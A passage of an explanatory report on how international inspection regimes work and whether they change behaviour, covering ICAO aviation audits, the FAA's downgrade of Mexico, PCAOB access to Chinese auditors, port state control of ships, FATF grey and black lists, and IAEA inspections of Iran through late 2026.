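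Some scores are also old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the programme carried out 20 activities in 2025 and had seven postponements. At that rate, visiting every member once would take almost ten years, and not all of these activities are full audits. The official in charge of monitoring wants to explore a time limit for old results. ICAO also recorded 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985, or about one for every three it opened.

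A determined government can improve quickly. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026, after a visit to check whether the country had corrected earlier problems. Such visits focus on what a state claims to have fixed, so they are more likely to raise a score than to uncover new faults.

### Mexico's downgrade and recovery

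ICAO's audits carry little direct penalty, but a similar American programme can cost a country's airlines a lot of money. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards and puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on those foreign airlines' planes.

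The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 after finding that the country's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. Aeroméxico and its Mexican rivals could not open new American routes just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, while American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The FAA had not accused the Mexican airlines of being unsafe. They were restricted because of their government's shortcomings, which gave them a strong reason to press it for reform.

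FAA specialists also helped the Mexican authority correct the problems, and Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored the top rating that September, nearly 28 months after the downgrade.

Mexico needed both a penalty and technical help, which scholars tend to present as alternatives. The lost routes made reform urgent for people with influence, and technical help made it possible. But a penalty does not guarantee lasting change. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating about four months later, so Mexico's aviation authority either let its standards fall again or had never fully solved its problems.

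### Do higher scores prevent accidents?

ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since its audits began with the number it would expect if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level recorded between 1975 and 1999. Traffic grew so much that the projected number is far higher than the actual one. ICAO attributes the difference partly to its audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures.

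This comparison can't show how much the audits contributed. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training would have kept improving without them, and the number of fatal accidents had already been trending downward since 1975, according to ICAO. A more useful study would compare countries whose scores rose with similar countries whose scores did not.

Such a study would be difficult because fatal accidents have become so rare. ICAO counted four worldwide in 2025 on scheduled commercial flights by larger aeroplanes, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident about every 90 years, so its record over a decade is almost useless for judging its regulator. The world's annual death toll is not a much better measure. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025 even though the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because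 one crash killed 260 people. Researchers would probably do better to study serious incidents, such as planes running off the runway, provided that weak regulators record them.

### How American inspectors reached China's auditors

China had the staff and the legal authority to admit American audit inspectors but refused for more than a decade. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Its inspectors review a sample of finished audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

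China argued that the files could contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to inspect them on its territory. Roughly 200 Chinese companies still sold shares to American investors. The risks became clear in 2020, when the Nasdaq-listed coffee chain Luckin admitted that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The burden fell on Chinese companies that wanted American capital, and they could not avoid the ban by hiring a more honest auditor if their government still refused access.

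In August 2022, the two governments' regulators signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files, and interview staff. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have made it easier for Beijing to sign. Inspectors started work in Hong Kong in September, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access.

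Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections* (2023) reports that inspectors examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies of the kind China had previously put off limits. They found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. In these seven audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The firms pointed out that the inspectors had not found any of the opinions wrong.

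Seven out of eight, though alarming, is weak evidence about Chinese auditors as a group. Even if the inspectors had chosen the audits at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent. The PCAOB's chair at the time, Erica Williams, said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. An American firm did about as badly. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 25 of the 29 audits they reviewed at BDO USA in 2023, or 86 percent.

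The two firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 audited 40 percent of the American-listed market served by auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. Williams expected the PCAOB to have inspected firms with 99 percent of that market by the end of 2023. The PCAOB was still publishing reports on firms from both places in December 2025, including Da Hua in mainland China and BDO in Hong Kong. Reports usually appear months after the inspectors finish, so these reports are better evidence of access in 2024 and early 2025 than in 2026.

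China's change of position supports Downs and his colleagues. Chinese officials admitted the inspectors once refusal threatened to shut Chinese companies out of American markets, and they needed no training to open the files. The threat was credible partly because the United States controlled access to the money the companies wanted. It would have been much weaker if they could have raised that money as easily elsewhere.

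### Did access improve the audits?

For years, some governments admitted PCAOB inspectors while others, including China's, kept them out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in the two groups of countries. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

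This suggests that the prospect of inspection made auditors more careful. The evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat trial, because governments chose whether to admit inspectors, and those that refused may have differed in other ways that affected their auditors. Lamoreaux also had to rely on indirect signs of quality, since an auditor who issues more warnings may be more honest or only more cautious. Still, three different measures pointed in the same direction, so a real improvement is the most likely explanation.

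### Better audits or softer inspections?

The inspecting side's willingness can change too. In August 2026, the PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest American audit firms. Ho and Flook give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
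| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The firms say their audits have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte mentions its use of AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, reduced its budget and required it to cut staff. One large law firm told clients there had never been a better time to challenge the inspectors' findings.

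Audit firms see a draft of their report and can ask the PCAOB to change it before publication. The board approved the four largest firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 it dated two of them 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The blog post suggests that the later reports may have taken longer because the firms were contesting findings. It also notes that in 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the improvement, but in 2026 it offered no explanation. The post describes its argument as speculative because the law keeps the review process secret.

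The fall in serious audit deficiencies is unlikely to be due to chance. Inspectors found them in about 50 of 255 audits at the four largest firms in 2024 and about 20 of 256 in 2025. If the rate had kept improving as it did from 2023 to 2024, it would have been 14 percent in 2025, or about 36 audits. At that rate, random variation would produce 20 or fewer well under one percent of the time.

Two facts make deliberate leniency towards the four largest firms somewhat less likely. The two smaller firms also improved a great deal, although their rates fell by a smaller proportion. Ho and Flook also note that preliminary findings had already pointed to better results in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. But inspectors can become more lenient without an order from the board, especially if they fear for their jobs.

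The PCAOB chooses many audits by risk, so changes in its selection could also affect the rate. If the true share of deficient audits had stayed at 20 percent, inspectors or the board would have had to overlook three of every five deficient audits they would previously have reported. An independent team could test this by reinspecting a random sample of the 2025 audits. Until someone does, the fall from 20 to 8 percent is not good evidence that audits improved by that much.

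The dispute also matters for China. Williams promised that the PCAOB would act immediately if Beijing obstructed its inspectors, but a later board has to decide whether to keep that promise. If Chinese officials come to believe it won't, the law that persuaded them to open the files will put much less pressure on them.

### Choosing a remedy

Capacity and willingness can vary independently, so a host government may fall into any of four groups:

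| Host government | Example | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capable and willing | South Africa after its 1993 confession | Clear rules and routine checks |
| Willing but weak | Developing countries that could not report on ozone-depleting chemicals | Money, training and more time |
| Capable but unwilling | China before the 2022 audit agreement | Loss of something it values, or a less revealing inspection |
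| Weak and unwilling | A hypothetical regulator with three inspectors and a minister who profits from the violations | Checks outside the country, plus penalties and help |

Even a capable and willing government needs checking, because a later government may be less cooperative and individual firms can still cheat. But inspectors can rely more on such a government's regulators, as the FDA does when it accepts reports from foreign agencies it trusts.

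A weak government may be able to rely on outside expertise. Some countries with few aviation specialists delegate part of the work to a regional organisation, although ICAO still holds each country responsible for the result. This is often more realistic than expecting every small state to train its own experts in every field, from aircraft maintenance to air traffic control.

The remedy for a capable but unwilling government depends on why it refuses. A trade penalty can work if the government is protecting its companies or its pride. If it fears an attack, as Iran may have when it refused to let nuclear inspectors into sites that had been bombed, more pressure could confirm the fear. It might respond better to limits on what inspectors may record, or to a credible promise not to attack.

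When a government is both weak and unwilling, outsiders can use the powers they have at home, such as stopping drugs at the border or detaining unsafe ships. These measures protect the importing country, but they do little for people who live near the factory or buy its products elsewhere.

A government's cooperation can also vary by subject. China agreed to full inspections of its auditors while continuing to restrict American checks on exported chips. Its regulators were able to cooperate in both cases, but China had different interests at stake in each.

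Outsiders often can't tell at first whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply, particularly since an unwilling one has good reason to claim it lacks the means. They can offer training and money, with a deadline for compliance and a penalty for missing it. A government that wants to comply should accept the trainers and let them see its records. If a government refuses free help, or takes the money but still keeps inspectors out of the same few buildings, its claim that it lacks capacity becomes much less convincing.

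## What do routine inspections find, and do penalties change behaviour?

A deadline backed by a penalty works only if rule-breakers expect to end up worse off. That depends on how likely they are to be caught and how serious the consequences are. Ship inspections and international reviews of money-laundering laws provide evidence on both.

### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a violator gains g if nobody catches it, and ends up c worse off than if it had complied if somebody does. If p is the chance of being caught, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

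(1 − p) × g − p × c

Suppose a violator gains g if it goes unpenalised and loses c if it is penalised, and p is the chance of a penalty. Its expected gain falls below zero when p is greater than g / (g + c). If it could gain 10 or lose 90, a chance above 10 percent will deter it, provided it weighs expected gains against losses. If it could lose only 10, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. The violator loses nothing when inspectors notice a violation but nobody penalises it, so p has to include the chances that inspectors get access, that they detect the violation and that a penalty follows.

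The formula assumes that inspectors never penalise those who comply. If they wrongly penalise a share q of them, complying becomes less attractive, and the detection probability must exceed (g + q × c) / (g + c). With a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and a 5 percent rate of false penalties, the required probability rises from 10 to 14.5 percent.

The formula also assumes that people weigh the gain from a violation against the loss. A shipowner who does not know that a fire door has stopped closing is not doing this, and a larger fine will not help a crew that has no spare parts.

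A third problem is that inspectors adapt, which game theorists study as the "inspection game". Suppose an inspection costs the inspectorate 1 and catching a violator is worth 20 to it. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of sites violate the rule. If violations fall below that level, the inspectorate stops inspecting, owners notice, and violations rise again. The two sides settle where 5 percent of sites violate the rule and inspectors visit just often enough to make owners indifferent between complying and violating. If a visit always finds any violation, inspectors visit half of all sites when the penalty c is 10, and a tenth of them when c is 90. In this model, a larger penalty reduces inspections but leaves violations unchanged.

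An inspectorate can escape this trap by committing to a schedule and keeping to it even when it finds little. Port inspectors do something like this.

### How ports choose which ships to board

The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, is mainly responsible for the ship's safety. Many flag states do this badly, so countries inspect the foreign ships that enter their ports. Regional agreements let them share the results and avoid boarding the same ship at every stop. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding covers 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, not counting Russia, which it suspended in 2022. The Tokyo agreement has 22 members around the Asia-Pacific.

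Both agreements sort ships into high, standard and low risk. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) lists the seven criteria that the Paris system adopted for 2011: the ship's type, age and flag, the record of the company that runs it, the record of the organisation that certified it, and the numbers of deficiencies and detentions in the previous 36 months. In the Paris region a high-risk ship is due for another inspection after about six months and a low-risk ship after two to three years, so owners with good records face fewer interruptions.

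Ships have a high chance of being inspected by the standards of other regimes. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* estimates that inspectors boarded 66 percent of the roughly 30,000 ships that visited the region that year. High-risk ships accounted for 41 percent of the inspections.

### What the inspectors find

The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) gives comparable figures for its own region in 2025:

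| | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found a deficiency | 60% | 65% |
| Deficiencies per inspection | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Inspections that led to detention | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Fire safety, as a share of all deficiencies | 17% | 20% |

Most inspections find something wrong, but few find anything serious enough to keep the ship in port. Inspectors detain a ship if sailing would endanger the people on board or the marine environment. In the Paris region, the most common specific faults include poor safety management, fire doors that don't work, and missing or faulty crew employment agreements. In the Asia-Pacific, faults in fixed fire-extinguishing systems led to detention most often.

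Inspection results depend partly on what inspectors look for. From September to November 2025, both agreements ran a campaign on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between oceans. That year, the Tokyo members recorded three times as many ballast water deficiencies as in 2024, and the Paris members about 65 percent more. Much of the increase presumably came from closer checks rather than from worse ballast systems.

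Port inspections also provide a check on private certifiers. Most flag states leave much of the technical checking to classification societies, which shipowners pay. When port inspectors detain a ship, they record whether the society should have caught the fault. In the Paris region in 2025, they held the Norwegian society DNV responsible for 10 such faults across 53,064 certificates, and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping for 16 across 598, about 140 times as many per certificate. The Bulgarian society may certify older ships, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Owners pay both societies, so certificates paid for by the inspected party are not always bad, at least when someone else regularly checks the same ships.

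### Ranking flags and banning ships

The Paris agreement ranks flag states by how often inspectors detained their ships over the previous three years. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as acceptable and allows for luck. A flag goes on the black list if its number of detentions exceeds

N × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. Saint Kitts and Nevis had 372 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of about 35 detentions. It had 42, so it is on the black list. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the limit for the white list, and flags between the two limits are grey. The latest ranking has 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

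The allowance for luck favours small fleets. Tunisia is still grey despite 5 detentions in 31 inspections (16 percent), because a rate that high over so few inspections could be bad luck. Panama is white, with a rate of 6 percent over 5,731 inspections.

Inspectors detain ships from the lowest-ranked flags far more often than other ships. In 2025 ships from the ten black-listed flags accounted for 5 percent of inspections but 20 percent of detentions. Inspections of these ships led to detention 17 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for all other ships.

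A small number of ships repeatedly fail inspections. The Tokyo agreement publishes a monthly list of ships that inspectors have detained at least three times in twelve months. In 2025, 52 ships appeared on it, out of nearly 20,000 inspected. At three detentions each, they would account for 156, or about an eighth of the region's total for the year, although some of those detentions probably took place in 2024.

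Members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on port state control can ban a ship from all their ports. They imposed 19 bans in 2025 and 45 over three years. Repeated detentions led to 33 of the 45 bans. Another 11 were for ships that failed to go to the repair yard they had been sent to, and one was for a ship that sailed while under detention. Ships whose flags are now on the memorandum's black list received 34 of the bans.

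The deterrence condition suggests why a ban matters more than a detention. Suppose an owner can save $60,000 by skipping a repair, and the ship earns $15,000 a day. If inspectors catch the fault and detain the ship for five days, the owner loses $75,000 in income and still has to pay for the repair. The chance of being caught has to exceed 44 percent to deter the owner. A first ban lasts at least three months. If the ship sat idle for 90 days, the owner would lose $1.35 million, and a ban would deter the owner if its chance were above about 4 percent. In practice, the ship would probably find work elsewhere. If it earned two thirds of its usual income, the loss would be $450,000 and the necessary chance about 12 percent.

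### Do inspected ships get better?

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 to test whether an inspection leads to fewer deficiencies at the next one. In the 874 cases where inspectors boarded the same ship again, the number of deficiencies was an estimated 63 percent lower the second time.

This is a large effect, but the study had no comparison group of similar, uninspected ships, so some of the improvement could have happened anyway. A ship's condition varies from month to month, and if inspectors return mostly to ships that were in unusually poor condition, those ships will tend to look better at the next visit even if the owner has done nothing. An owner may also fix the faults on the inspector's list and neglect everything else.

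The later study by Mejia and colleagues examined 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009 to see whether the same kind of deficiency recurred. A ship with a fire safety deficiency at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, compared with an average probability of 36 percent. The increase was about the same for deficiencies in living conditions and in the ship's structure. For management failures, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

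The two results are compatible, because inspections may get owners to make many repairs and still leave a badly run ship in worse condition than a well-run one. Old ships were especially likely to repeat some faults, and the researchers suggest that these repairs cost more. The deterrence condition would predict this, because an owner saves more by skipping a more expensive repair.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

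Reducing deficiencies is useful only if it also reduces fires, sinkings and spills. Sabine Knapp and her co-authors have done much of the research on whether it does, and their results are mixed.

Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, combined insurance values with records of more than half a million ship arrivals and inspections from the United States and Australia. They estimated that a port state inspection saved an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in accident costs, depending on the type of ship. The median saving was much lower, at $20,000 to $45,000, because a minority of inspections, especially of large and old ships, prevent very expensive losses.

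An earlier study, *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006), compared inspection records with 11,700 casualties, the industry's term for accidents. It found that inspecting a ship very often did not necessarily reduce its chance of an accident and could be associated with a higher one. Inspections are unlikely to cause accidents, but inspectors board the ships they worry about most, so frequent inspections are partly a sign of danger. Any study that simply compares often-inspected ships with rarely inspected ones will therefore understate what inspections achieve.

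Heij and Knapp (2019) found in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* that a ship's probability of detention had very little correlation with its probability of a serious accident. Inspectors who choose ships by their likelihood of detention may therefore spend much of their time on ships unlikely to have an accident and miss more dangerous ones. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) had already concluded from a study of more than 400,000 arrivals that choosing ships partly by accident risk could make inspections considerably more useful.

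Detentions may still be useful despite the low correlation. If inspectors detain a ship with a broken fire pump and the owner repairs it, the repair may stop a later fire from spreading, but the data won't show the damage it prevented. Successful detentions would therefore weaken the correlation, though they probably don't account for almost all of its weakness.

The pandemic provided a rough natural experiment because inspections in the Tokyo region fell from 31,372 in 2019 to 19,416 in 2020 and did not recover until 2023. *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry* (Knapp, 2020) estimated that inspections normally avert accident costs equal to 25 to 40 percent of the total value at risk worldwide, and that the drop in coverage cut this benefit by 6 to 11 percent. In 2023, inspectors detained ships in 4.3 percent of inspections, up from 3.1 percent in 2019. Owners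 may have neglected their ships while inspections were less frequent. But the pandemic also delayed repairs and stranded crews, and it would have damaged the fleet to some extent even if inspections had continued as normal.

Port inspections probably prevent some accidents, but the dollar figures come from models of what would otherwise have happened. A port authority could get a firmer answer by randomly choosing some ordinary-risk ships for extra inspections and following the whole group for several years. The study would need a great many ships because serious accidents are rare.

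### Changing flags and avoiding ports

An owner with a bad record can register the ship under another flag, known as flag-hopping, or switch to a different certifier. Mejia and colleagues mention both practices. Neither gives the ship a completely fresh start, because its risk rating still takes into account its own deficiencies and detentions, its age and the company that runs it. In January 2026, after a trial in 2025, the Tokyo agreement also began publishing lists of the best and worst companies. This should make it harder for an operator to hide behind a new flag, unless it also sets up a new company.

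Some owners sail their ships without a genuine flag, and both agreements report an increase in ships with fraudulent registrations or certificates. The Paris MoU is also concerned about substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. These ships escape its inspections because inspectors normally board ships only in port.

Inspections can look more successful than they are when ships in bad condition avoid strict ports. Suppose 100 ships use a region's ports. Ten are in bad condition and have a 50 percent chance of detention, while the other 90 have a 1 percent chance. The overall detention rate is 5.9 percent. If five of the bad ships move to ports with laxer inspectors, the region's rate falls to 3.6 percent, even though no ships have been repaired.

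A higher detention rate does not necessarily mean stricter inspectors either. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, found that differences between national authorities mostly reflected the ships that called at their ports. A ship's age contributed 40 percent of the explanation for detentions, the organisation that certified it 31 percent and the place of inspection 17 percent. This may help explain the high rate around the Black Sea, where inspectors detained 9.07 percent of the ships they inspected in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. That rate is a share of ships, while the Paris and Tokyo rates are shares of inspections, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.

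### Putting a country on a list

A group of governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no equivalent of a port's power to detain a ship, so it relies on publicity to put pressure on countries with weak banking laws. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to find out who really owns an account and to report suspicious transactions. Most countries have committed to them, either as FATF members or through regional bodies.

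A team of experts from other governments and international organisations reviews each country about once every ten years. The team first compares the country's laws with the recommendations, then visits to see how well the laws work. It discusses its draft report with the government, and the members debate the report before publishing it. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on one of two public lists. The grey list is for governments that have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The black list is for the worst cases, and the FATF has told its members to impose restrictions on some of these countries, including Iran and North Korea.

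Countries do better at passing laws than at enforcing them. In a 2022 stocktaking report, the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 36 percent in 2012. One of the weakest areas was finding out who controls anonymous companies. About half the countries had adequate laws on this, but only about one in ten applied them effectively. Aviation audits show a similar gap between laws and enforcement.

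### Do banks punish listed countries?

The lists' power is usually explained by how banks and investors punish listed countries. A bank that deals with a listed country has to make extra checks, which take time and money, so it may charge more or stop doing business there. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this gives governments a reason to change their laws, provided that investors trust the assessor and the country is competing for capital. Her statistical analysis of 2010 to 2015 linked listing to a fall of about 14 percent in banks' cross-border liabilities, a measure of international lending.

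Kida and Paetzold (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, also found a large effect. They used a machine-learning method to compare countries before and after grey-listing, and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that the market mechanism works like this. The 14 percent estimate is based on only ten of the 47 listed countries, because the others lacked some of the required economic data. Without the control variables that needed those data, the comparison can include all 47 countries and 88 that the FATF never listed. The estimated fall then shrinks to less than 3 percent, which could be chance. The 14 percent estimate is also suspiciously large, since the median fall in these liabilities during the 2007–2009 financial crisis was about 10 percent. Similar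 tests on foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows and World Bank aid found no clear harm either.

Banks have reasons to give the FATF limited attention. They must check customers against dozens of other lists, some of which conflict, and they can buy detailed profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. A bank that knows a Turkish exporter well learns little from Turkey's place on a list. Researchers who posed as suspicious customers found that many banks were willing to serve them.

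The results of these studies differ too much to support a single figure for the cost of being listed. The studies used different data and methods, and listed countries often have economic troubles that would drive capital away even if they were not listed. The Fund's estimate could be right for some countries, but it looks too high as an average.

Governments act as though listing will hurt them. One official compared the prospect to a gun to the head, and fear of being listed helped push reforms through in Thailand and the Philippines. The expectation of a loss deters governments even if the loss never comes, but that expectation could fade if enough listed countries suffer no harm.

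When a country is penalised by being put on a list, a minister who wants it removed quickly will start with whatever reviewers can verify most easily. A new law is easier to verify than a change in how banks treat their customers. If reviewers accept the law as enough, listing will produce a lot of legislation and much less enforcement. Reviewers could reduce this problem by asking for prosecutions, seized assets, or results from sending test customers to banks.

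### Penalties that close a market

For both ships in port and Indian drug plants, about half or more of inspections find a problem, but only about one in twenty finds a serious one. An inspectorate that treated every deficiency as a crime would overwhelm itself and antagonise thousands of firms that are mostly trying to comply. It makes more sense to require repairs for ordinary faults and save heavy penalties for the few owners who keep failing.

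For those few, losing access to a market seems to work best as a penalty, and the loss can far exceed any fine. A ship can be banned from European ports, Mexican airlines can be barred from adding American routes, and Chinese companies can lose access to American investors.

But a banned ship can still carry cargo between ports with lax inspections, and each additional ban makes those ports more useful to owners of substandard ships. The threat of losing market access also has little effect on a government that has already lost it. Iran and North Korea have been on the FATF's black list for years, but other sanctions had already cut them off from most of the world's banks.

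## What happens when a state defies the inspectors?

Inspectors can't force their way into a site. If a government shuts them out, they can only report the refusal to other governments. For nuclear safeguards, the last resort is the UN Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions. The IAEA's 35-country board has reported Iran to the Council twice. The first report, in 2006, led to sanctions within a year. The second, in September 2026, had led to no reported penalty by the end of November. By then, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

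### Iran's first referral

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Iran responded by ending the wider access it had voluntarily given inspectors under the Additional Protocol since 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when it did not. Russia and China voted for the first sanctions, which came in December 2006, 15 months after the finding.

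In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. It applied the Additional Protocol again from January 2016, and inspectors could monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra work at €10.4 million a year.

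The negotiators foresaw that Russia or China might later use a veto to protect Iran, so they arranged for a veto to restore sanctions rather than block them. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. That November the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran had broken a promise to restore access to one of the workshops, at Karaj, according to the Jerusalem Post. But Iran still let inspectors into its enrichment plants, almost daily according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. So for four years the IAEA knew how much uranium Iran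 had enriched but not how many centrifuges it had built.

### A finding, then an attack

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed since 2019 to give full answers about nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

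The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the estimate for the rest relies on what Iran had told them and on the plants' past operating records. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 percent. The stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten "significant quantities", each of which is the amount the IAEA considers a state might need for one bomb. News reports still quote the 440.9 kg figure, but it describes the stock on the day the bombing started, and nobody has checked it since.

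### The Cairo understanding and a second war

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared sites and material, and Iran agreed to report on the bombed plants. Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed the 30-day procedure that restored the old UN sanctions, although Russia and China deny that this was lawful. Iran then called the Cairo understanding void. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) notes that by 12 November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

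On 20 November the board demanded that Iran comply in full, and Iran formally ended the understanding the same day. In January 2026 the IAEA warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. Iran replied that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In February, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the uranium. The IAEA asked to enter the tunnels, and Iran refused.

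Grossi was advising on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

Inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr power station. Later that month, diplomacy seemed about to give them access to the other facilities. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. Under the final deal it outlined, Iran would deal with its enriched uranium, for example by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported a week later that Grossi was already working out arrangements for inspections. On 8 July President Trump declared the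 memorandum over. Between the June and September board meetings, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, not even Bushehr.

### The second referral

The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not vote to report it until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the five meetings, starting with the one in June 2025, at which the board put off the report to give Iran time.

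| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board reports Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| Board finds non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Board demands full compliance, November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| Board reports Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| Security Council agrees to discuss it, October 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The majority in 2026 was nearly as large as in 2006, but Russia and China had changed sides. Both voted to report Iran in 2006 and against doing so in 2026, and either can veto a new penalty in the Security Council. Eight days after the board's vote, they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto,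 this time on Iran* (2026), from Global Issues, describes the General Assembly's 1 October debate on the veto, which could not overturn it.

Russia and China couldn't keep the referral off the Council's agenda, because no veto applies to procedural votes. The Council met on 27 October and heard Grossi ask for access. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) had already described the referral as largely symbolic in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, and an International Crisis Group analyst told them it was "an exercise in futility".

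New sanctions might have changed little, because Western governments considered the old ones already back in force and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. Little was left to threaten Iran with except more bombing, and bombing gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

### What "not able to conclude" means

In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* correctly describes this as a gap in control rather than evidence of diversion, though the double negative is easy to misread as an accusation.

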